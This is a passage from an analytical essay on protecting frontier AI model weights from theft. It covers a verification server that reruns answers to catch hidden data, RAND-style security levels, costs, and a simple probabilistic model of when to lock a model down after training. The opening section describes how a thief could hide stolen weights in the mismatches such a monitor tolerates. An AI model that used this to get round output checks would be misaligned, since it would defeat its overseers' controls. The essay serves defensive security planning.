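The method relies on how models produce text. At each step, a model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software uses a random number to pick one. The random numbers are generated from a starting value called a seed. If a second computer runs the same model with the same seed, it should nearly always pick the same token. A separate verification server can therefore rerun the finished answer and flag tokens that the model was unlikely to have picked. Checking takes less computing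 time than writing, because a model can read a complete text in one pass but has to write it one token at a time.

The match is never perfect, because tiny numerical differences between machines sometimes change the choice. The verifier has to tolerate some mismatches, and a careful thief can hide data in them. Rinberg and colleagues estimated that on the largest open-weight model they tested, which has 30 billion weights, less than 0.5% of the outgoing information could carry stolen data without detection. That slows a theft by a factor of more than 200. In their example, an intruder would need over 200 days instead of about one to take a 1-terabyte model from a service that sends out 1 terabyte a day.

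The result assumes that the thief doesn't control the verifier, though they may control the server that answers customers. The verifier needs its own copy of the weights, so it must be guarded too. The method covers only data hidden in answers, so it doesn't prevent the theft of a backup. It also doesn't help if the model reveals its weights as part of its intended behaviour.

The 200-day figure also depends on traffic. If the service sent out ten times as much data, the same percentage would let the thief finish in 20 days. The largest model tested was only about a hundredth the size of the leading open-weight models. The method looks like a promising addition to a hardware cap, particularly for services that can't accept a low cap, but a developer would have to test it on its own models before relying on the figure.

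### What strong security costs

Published estimates of the cost mostly cover people and lost productivity, and the draft standard gives no prices. RAND's staffing figures allow a rough estimate of what the security team would cost. At SL3, the team should have at least two dozen people or 5% of the workforce, whichever is larger. If a specialist costs $500,000 a year, SL4's team of 100 costs $50 million a year, much less than the hundreds of millions of dollars it takes to train a leading model. New buildings and custom hardware would probably cost much more than the team.

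Money may not be the main obstacle for companies this large. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser whom Faisal quotes from the Financial Times, saw a mismatch between what AI companies say about the risks and what they spend on security. She thought they could do much more and that the government should require them to.

Slower research is harder to accept. Engineers are used to trying an idea within minutes, and requiring every program to be tested and signed could stretch that to days. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart warned that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of secret government programmes, where each person knows only a small part of the work, would have "prohibitive productivity costs" at an AI company. She also thought it would be extremely hard to get leading engineers to move to data centres in the desert, and that American security clearances take too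 long. Many of the companies' technical staff aren't US citizens, which makes clearances even harder to get.

The 2026 draft lets engineers work over encrypted links from secure offices in cities such as San Francisco, and it replaces government clearances with the company's own vetting. But large training runs across several sites may become impractical. The draft suggests that the sites could train separately and exchange their updates once a day on physical media, though it calls this idea speculative.

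The experts RAND consulted disagreed most about controls with drawbacks like these. Some insisted that the number of people with access to the weights had to fall to the low tens, while others considered that unnecessary or unrealistic. RAND thought safer interfaces could ease the conflict, since a researcher who can get results without reading the weights doesn't need full access to them.

#### Serving customers

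SL5 may rule out serving a model to the public, at least at first. In 2025 Thiergart listed as an open question whether a company could keep running a model for users at SL5. The draft standard avoids the problem by covering only development, training and internal use, on a network with no publicly accessible parts. Its rationale is that once AI can automate research, a model will be worth more to its developer for doing research than as a product.

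For customers, RAND proposed a sealed hardware module that stores the weights and runs the model but can't output the weights. Banks and certificate authorities already protect their most important encryption keys in similar devices, but a key is tiny, while a leading model needs dozens of chips that exchange data constantly. RAND knew of no such module in 2024. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) still listed building one among the ten most important projects for the field, along with confidential computing.

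Until such modules exist, a company could keep its most dangerous model at SL5 for internal use and sell weaker ones from ordinary data centres. It would lose some revenue, and defenders outside the company would not be able to use its best model.

### A stored model and a model in daily use

Many of these requirements come from using the model. A company that only wants to keep the files can encrypt them, store them on an offline drive in a vault, and give parts of the key to different people. No data has to leave, so the company doesn't need to limit or check the model's answers. It also doesn't need special chips, because nobody is running the model.

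| | One stored model | A model in daily use |
|---|---|---|
| State of the weights | Encrypted all the time | Decrypted inside the chips while they calculate |
| People with access | A few keyholders | Researchers, engineers and data-centre staff, through restricted interfaces |
| Outgoing data | None | Answers, logs and research results |
| Copies | One, perhaps with a backup | Up to thousands |
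| Main remaining danger | Keyholders who work together, or an earlier copy that somebody missed | All of these, plus hackers, faulty chips and compromised suppliers |
| Main cost | Nobody can use the model | Slower research and limits on customers |

A developer could therefore protect a stored model against most thieves years before it could protect a running one equally well. Preparing a vault would probably take weeks, compared with years for an SL5 data centre. The vault would leave a thief far fewer ways to steal the weights, but it wouldn't reach SL5 by itself, since a state could still coerce the keyholders or corrupt the equipment that encrypts the files.

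Storage has its own drawbacks. At SL5, RAND recommends having no backup way to recover a lost key, because anyone who found the backup could use it. If the keyholders lose their keys, the company can never recover the model. Storage also protects only the copies placed in it. An intruder on the machines that trained the model could have copied the weights before the developer encrypted the final version. As RAND pointed out, a single less secure copy is enough for a thief, however good the rest of the security is. The developer therefore has to find and delete every other copy, including late checkpoints.

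### Whether any company can withstand a determined state

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies, but its experts disagreed widely. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the leading states' top operations.

Later evidence counts against the view that SL3 is enough, since Anthropic, whose protections are close to SL3, doesn't claim to stop the most sophisticated state attackers. Companies now have a draft to work from. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to it, though they don't necessarily endorse everything in it. Nobody has built the complete system, and Gekker and colleagues still wrote in July that state threats "exceed what any single company can address alone". Three of them work for a company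 that sells security assessments to AI developers, so they have a commercial interest in more security work, but more than 20 experts from industry, government and elsewhere set the priorities.

Governments can provide some things that a company can't buy. They can check job applicants against intelligence records and share classified warnings about planned attacks. Government contractors can use encryption devices the NSA has certified to a higher standard than commercial ones. Thiergart and colleagues describe their system of private vetting as the best approximation a company can manage, but leave open whether it is good enough. The draft also allows a company's own security chief to certify its buildings, and they ask whether that certification means much.

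Thiergart thought SL5 would need this cooperation but SL4 and below would not. A company might therefore be able to stop most routine state operations by itself. Against the few that a government most wants to succeed, it can realistically hope to make theft harder and detection more likely. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage as the top priority, above any technical control. That makes sense if even the best defences can fail, since fear of retaliation might prevent attacks that those defences wouldn't stop.

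People disagree partly over what counts as withstanding a state's attempts to steal weights. Someone who demands near-certainty will call SL5 a failure even if its controls would stop nine in ten attempts.

### Training methods need separate protection

Even if all this security worked, the developer's methods could still be exposed. The SL3 limit of 400 kilobytes an hour would delay the theft of a 1-terabyte model for centuries, but a description of a new training technique might take only 10 kilobytes, which a thief could send out in 90 seconds.

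Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore created a second scale, with five levels for protecting what they call algorithmic insights, and identified 44 ways to steal or leak them. Those they consulted rated obtaining insights through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. An employee can innocently give away a method in a conference talk or a conversation with a friend. The main protection is to divide up the knowledge so that fewer people and computers hold a complete method.

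The lower levels on this scale are mostly good practice, and a company can probably reach the third without radically changing how it operates. The top two levels could involve government-style vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expected these measures to disrupt work more than the equivalent protection for weights, because a company can keep weights in a guarded building but has to let its researchers leave.

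The security scale for methods builds on the one for weights, partly because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. But the two levels don't have to match. A company could protect its weights at SL4 and its methods only at the second level if it thought thieves wanted the weights more.

That choice could have serious consequences if the company is wrong. About every eight months from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance. At that rate, even if the weights were perfectly secure, a rival that stole a year's worth of methods could train an equally good model with about a third of the computing power it would otherwise need.

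## How much security would make the trigger unnecessary

No company can eliminate the risk of theft, so whether it needs special precautions at the end of training depends on how much risk it can tolerate. One way to set a limit is to compare the harm expected from theft with the harm expected from publishing the weights on the day training ends, which the developer of a dangerous model would refuse to do. If the developer expects theft to do nearly as much harm as publication, it has a strong reason to act at once. If it expects a hundredth as much, good security and a check at release may be enough.

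### A simple model of theft

The model below is an original illustration, not a published estimate. Let h be the chance that someone steals the weights in a given month. Let T be the replication lag in months, counted from the end of training.

Publishing the weights immediately would give outsiders the model T months early. A thief usually gains less time, because part of the lag has passed by the time of the theft.

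Assume that h stays the same throughout. The chance that nobody has stolen the weights after t months is then e^(−ht), where e is about 2.718, so the chance that somebody has is 1 − e^(−ht). Adding up (integrating) that chance over the whole period from 0 to T gives the expected extra time, in months, that a thief holds the model:

T − (1 − e^(−hT))/h

When hT is small, the chance of a theft during the lag is about hT. The theft is as likely to come early as late, so on average it comes halfway through and leaves the thief T/2 months. Multiplying the two shows that the expression above is close to hT²/2.

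If h = 1% and T = 8, the expected extra time is 0.31 months, or nine to ten days, which is 4% of the eight months that publication would give. The eight-month lag comes from CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, which found that the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models (CAISI 2026). On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the gap was only about two months.

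The values h = 5% and T = 12 would fit a developer that keeps a model to itself for four months before rivals start an eight-month catch-up. The expected extra time is then about 3 months, or 25% of what publication would give. The shortcut hT²/2 gives 3.6 months, so it overstates the risk when theft is fairly likely.

Both values of h are guesses, but a little evidence suggests that 1% is reasonable. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, reported a strong consensus in a poll at AI security workshops that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030. If that meant a 90% chance over the 57 months from April 2025, the rate would be about 4% a month for the whole industry, or 1% for each of four equally exposed companies. Compared with that estimate, 5% for one company is pessimistic.

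### How low the chance has to be

A month with a thief may be more or less harmful than a month in which everyone has the model. Let r be the harm per month in the thief's hands, relative to publication. The expected harm from theft is then about rhT/2 of the harm from publication. To keep it below a share s, the developer needs

h < 2s/(rT)

With s = 1%, r = 1 and T = 8, the limit is 0.25% a month, or about 3% a year. That is a quarter of the chance in the milder of the two worked cases.

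| Case | Highest tolerable chance per month | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| s = 1%, r = 1, T = 8 | 0.25% | 3% |
| Shorter lag: T = 4 | 0.5% | 6% |
| Longer lag: T = 12 | 0.17% | 2% |
| A secretive state steals a model that is dangerous mainly in amateurs' hands: r = 0.05 | 5% | 45% |
| A state steals a model that gives it a large advantage: r = 2, T = 12 | 0.08% | 1% |
| Publication would be ten times as harmful, so s falls to 0.1% | 0.025% | 0.3% |
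| One irreversible act, with a 1% chance of theft tolerated over eight months | 0.13% | 1.5% |

#### Which thief, and for how long

The value of r can be greater than 1 because a state that secretly steals the model gains an advantage over its rivals and over defenders. Publication gives the model to the state, its rivals and defenders alike, so the state gains no such advantage.

The contributions of different kinds of thief roughly add up. Suppose criminals who would publish the files have a 0.1% chance of stealing them each month, a state has a 1% chance, and T is 8 for both. For a model that helps amateurs build weapons, r might be 1 for the criminals and 0.05 for the state. The criminals contribute 0.4% of publication's harm and the state 0.2%, even though the state is ten times as likely to succeed. For a model that automates AI research, r might be 0.05 for the criminals and 2 for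 the state. The criminals contribute 0.02% and the state about 8%. So the developer of the first model should worry most about criminals, and the developer of the second almost entirely about states.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that stolen weights become less valuable if developers get more of a model's ability from heavy computation at the time of use, because the thief has to pay for that computation. People who download published weights have to pay for it too, so high running costs reduce the harm from both theft and publication. They may also raise r for a state with plenty of chips, because they price out most of the other people who would have used a published model.

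A longer lag gives thieves more time to succeed and makes success more valuable, so doubling T quadruples the expected extra time. The lag for the most dangerous models could well be longer than average. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open models were four to seven months behind on hacking tests, but warned that this didn't predict how soon they would match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In a joint test, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 was still significantly worse at hacking than the newest models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

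#### Faster progress and irreversible harm

Rapid progress could shorten T, since rivals speed up as well. But if a month's lead comes to mean twice as much ability, both theft and publication do more harm. The main weakness of measuring theft against publication is that the ratio between them doesn't show this increase. If publishing a model would kill 100,000 people in expectation, a 1% share is 1,000 expected deaths, which few people would call tolerable. The developer therefore has to lower s as the stakes rise. Anthropic's recommendation that theft shouldn't make catastrophe "significantly more likely" doesn't specify the equivalent number.

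Expected time is also the wrong measure for harm that happens once and can't be undone. If a thief needs only a few days to release a pathogen, seven months with the model is little more dangerous than one, so the right measure is the chance of any theft before the lag ends, 1 − e^(−hT). With h = 1% and T = 8, that is 7.7%, about twice the share that expected time gives. If the thief needs six months of work with the model first, only a theft in the first two months leaves enough time before the lag ends, and the chance falls to 2%.

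### Why a security level doesn't supply the number

RAND's security levels aren't probabilities, so they don't give a value of h for SL3 or SL4. RAND called them a "rough tool" for relating protective measures to likely results. Its feasibility ratings don't give h either. They estimate whether a single operation could carry out one kind of attack on an average technology company with roughly SL1 security, and an attack counts as a success even if it only gets the thief closer to the weights.

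The monthly chance also depends on how often people try. If a company faces three serious attempts a year and each has a 1% chance of success, h is 0.25%, which just meets the limit in the first row of the table. If it faces 12 such attempts with the same security, h is 1%, four times the limit.

Dean did attach a probability to the levels, counting a company as having reached one if it has a 95% chance of withstanding a single attempt by the matching class of attacker to steal the weights in under two months. If such attempts follow one another without a break, h is about 2.6% a month. With an eight-month lag and r = 1, the expected harm from theft would then be about 10% of that from publication. To reduce that to 1%, the company would have to stop 99.5% of the attempts. So a company could meet this fairly demanding definition of a level and still fall far short of the security the model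 requires.

Attackers may also hold back. Banerjee suggested that a state might get only one chance to steal a model, because the developer would tighten its security afterwards, though he wouldn't be surprised if the state got many. A state that expects only one chance has a reason to wait for a more valuable model. Years without a theft would then be weak evidence about h for the first model that could automate AI research.

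### What the trigger is worth

A precaution at the end of training helps only if it lowers h or reduces the harm after a theft. A meeting that leaves the files where they were does neither unless it leads to further action.

Security matters most in the early months, because a thief who comes early gets the longest head start. With T = 8, removing all risk in the first month would cut the expected extra time by 23%, although that month is only an eighth of the period. The end of training is also a convenient time to restrict access, because many of the people who worked on the training no longer need it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers the weights after post-training the most likely immediate target, and its first line of defence is to give people access only while they need it.

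The table compares four choices for a model with an eight-month lag. It assumes, for illustration, that restricted use halves the monthly chance of theft and that offline storage cuts it to a tenth.

| Choice | Monthly chance of theft | Thief's expected extra months if the choice lasts one month | If it lasts all eight | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal internal use | 1% | 0.31 | 0.31 | None |
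| Restricted internal use | 0.5% | 0.28 | 0.16 | Somewhat slower research |
| Offline storage | 0.1% | 0.25 | 0.03 | Nobody can use the model |
| Deletion | 0 | Not applicable | 0 | Losing the model, or paying to retrain it |

A month of offline storage saves about 0.065 months, or two days, of expected thief's time. Suppose the month's delay costs the developer and its customers $200 million. With r = 1, storage is worth it only if publishing the weights would do more than about $3 billion of harm a month. In the pessimistic case, where h is 5% and T is 12, a month of storage that again cuts the risk to a tenth saves about 0.39 months, which lowers the threshold to about $510 million of harm a month. The harm from a model that could help start a pandemic easily exceeds both thresholds, but the harm from one that makes ordinary fraud a little easier might not reach even the lower one.

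In that month, restricted use gives more than half the benefit of storage and lets research continue. A developer should therefore restrict access first, and move the model offline only if the test results are alarming or the developer can't control access well enough.

Deletion looks poor by comparison, since it saves only 0.03 months more than storage over the eight months. It also doesn't protect the developer's methods, which a thief could use to build a comparable model. Deletion makes sense mainly when the developer can't secure even one offline copy.

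#### When a delay gains nothing

The figures for storage assume that rivals keep catching up while the model is offline. They may not, if they rely on its public release to distil it or learn from it. If a month in storage delays both the release and every rival's equivalent model by a month, the weights still face the same eight months of ordinary exposure afterwards. The thief's expected gain is then unchanged, even if the storage is perfectly secure.

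Rivals don't depend entirely on the released model, so a month's delay should do some good in practice. But a developer shouldn't rely on the delay alone, because the month is much more useful if the developer spends it installing better security or helping defenders fix the weaknesses the model can attack.

The trigger also doesn't protect against an intruder who is already inside when training ends. A 1% chance of immediate theft adds 0.08 months to the thief's expected time, which uses up the whole 1% allowance for a model with an eight-month lag. Only security during training can reduce that risk.

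Delay is more attractive for a developer that is far ahead. A long lead means a large T, so theft would be especially damaging, and the developer can wait a month without being overtaken. If a rival is about to finish an equally good model, waiting would set the developer back more and give it less protection. The case for a lockdown is therefore weakest in a close race, provided that the likely thieves could soon get the rival's model. If the rival guards its model well, T may still be long for a criminal or a foreign government, in which case the developer faces a large risk from theft and would also lose a lot by waiting.

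### Three kinds of model

#### No plausible catastrophic use

SL2 is enough for a model that couldn't plausibly help cause a catastrophe. Even publishing its weights would do limited harm, so avoiding a small share of that harm isn't worth a delay. SL2 exists today, and RAND's experts largely agreed about what it requires. A company may want more security to protect its investment, which is a commercial decision.

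The developer still has to know that the model belongs in this group. If a model is anywhere near the frontier, the developer should test it when training ends and again after major upgrades. The developer can use the model normally once the results rule out the dangerous abilities. A small company with an ordinary model can skip most of this, particularly if a better model is already free to download, since T is then zero.

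#### Useful to small groups

For a model that could help a small group make a known biological weapon or disable hospitals, the main worry is a thief who publishes or sells the weights. SL3 would probably be enough, because it is meant to stop criminal gangs and ordinary insiders. But it would have to be a strong SL3. If there are ten serious attempts a year, each can have at most about a 0.3% chance of success to stay within the 3% annual limit.

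Outside assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, and nobody has shown publicly that either meets a limit like 3% a year. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some other developers have made no public security commitments.

Until a developer can show that it has reached this standard, it should remove spare copies and restrict access on the day training ends, then test a version without safeguards within about a month. Staff who need the model can keep using it on well-guarded machines, but wider internal use should wait for the test results. Independent evaluators could check that the restrictions are enforced. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's, who would be well placed to do this.

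Company rules don't reliably require any of it. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses much greater risks than earlier ones, but only if those risks come from misalignment or automated research. Anthropic could keep a model that was unusually good at helping with biological weapons in-house without having to publish this analysis.

If the model could help a well-funded team create a *new* biological weapon, SL3 is too low. The team might be able to pay for a theft that SL3 wouldn't stop, and a single success could be catastrophic. Roughly SL4 would be appropriate, as Anthropic recommends, but no leading developer is known to have it. Such a model should stay on an isolated network, with a small group of users, until its developer has that level of security.

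#### Decisive for a state

A model that could automate AI research or break widely used encryption might give a government a lasting advantage, so it would probably be a top-priority target for theft. SL4 security isn't enough to protect such a target. SL5 is the lowest level designed to do so, and no system meets it yet.

Even SL5 might not be enough. It is defined as security that could plausibly stop "most" top-priority operations, so one in five could still succeed. If a state launched one such operation every two years, the chance of theft would be about 10% a year, ten times the limit in the table for a model of this kind. The developer would also need government help, including a credible threat of retaliation, to reduce the number of attempts.

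SL5 will not arrive soon. Dean expected the move from SL3 to SL5 to take about 12 months with top-priority government support and AI systems that are superhuman at security. The task force behind the draft standard aims for companies to be *ready to switch* to SL5 by 2028 or 2029. A developer that expects to train a decisive model before then should delay the run or train something less capable.

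If the developer ends up with such a model anyway, it should move the weights to an isolated network as soon as training ends, delete every other copy and tell the government. A small team could test the model there and use it to find flaws that defenders need to fix, but the developer shouldn't give it to thousands of employees or use it to run its research. These restrictions can end before SL5 is ready, because they stop being useful once the governments that might steal the model have something comparable. That could happen within 6 to 12 months if American companies' usual lead over Chinese ones is a guide. The developer would give up much of its head start by waiting that long, and it might reasonably refuse if a less careful rival were about to build the same thing, though it would then be using a model that it knows it can't protect from a determined state.
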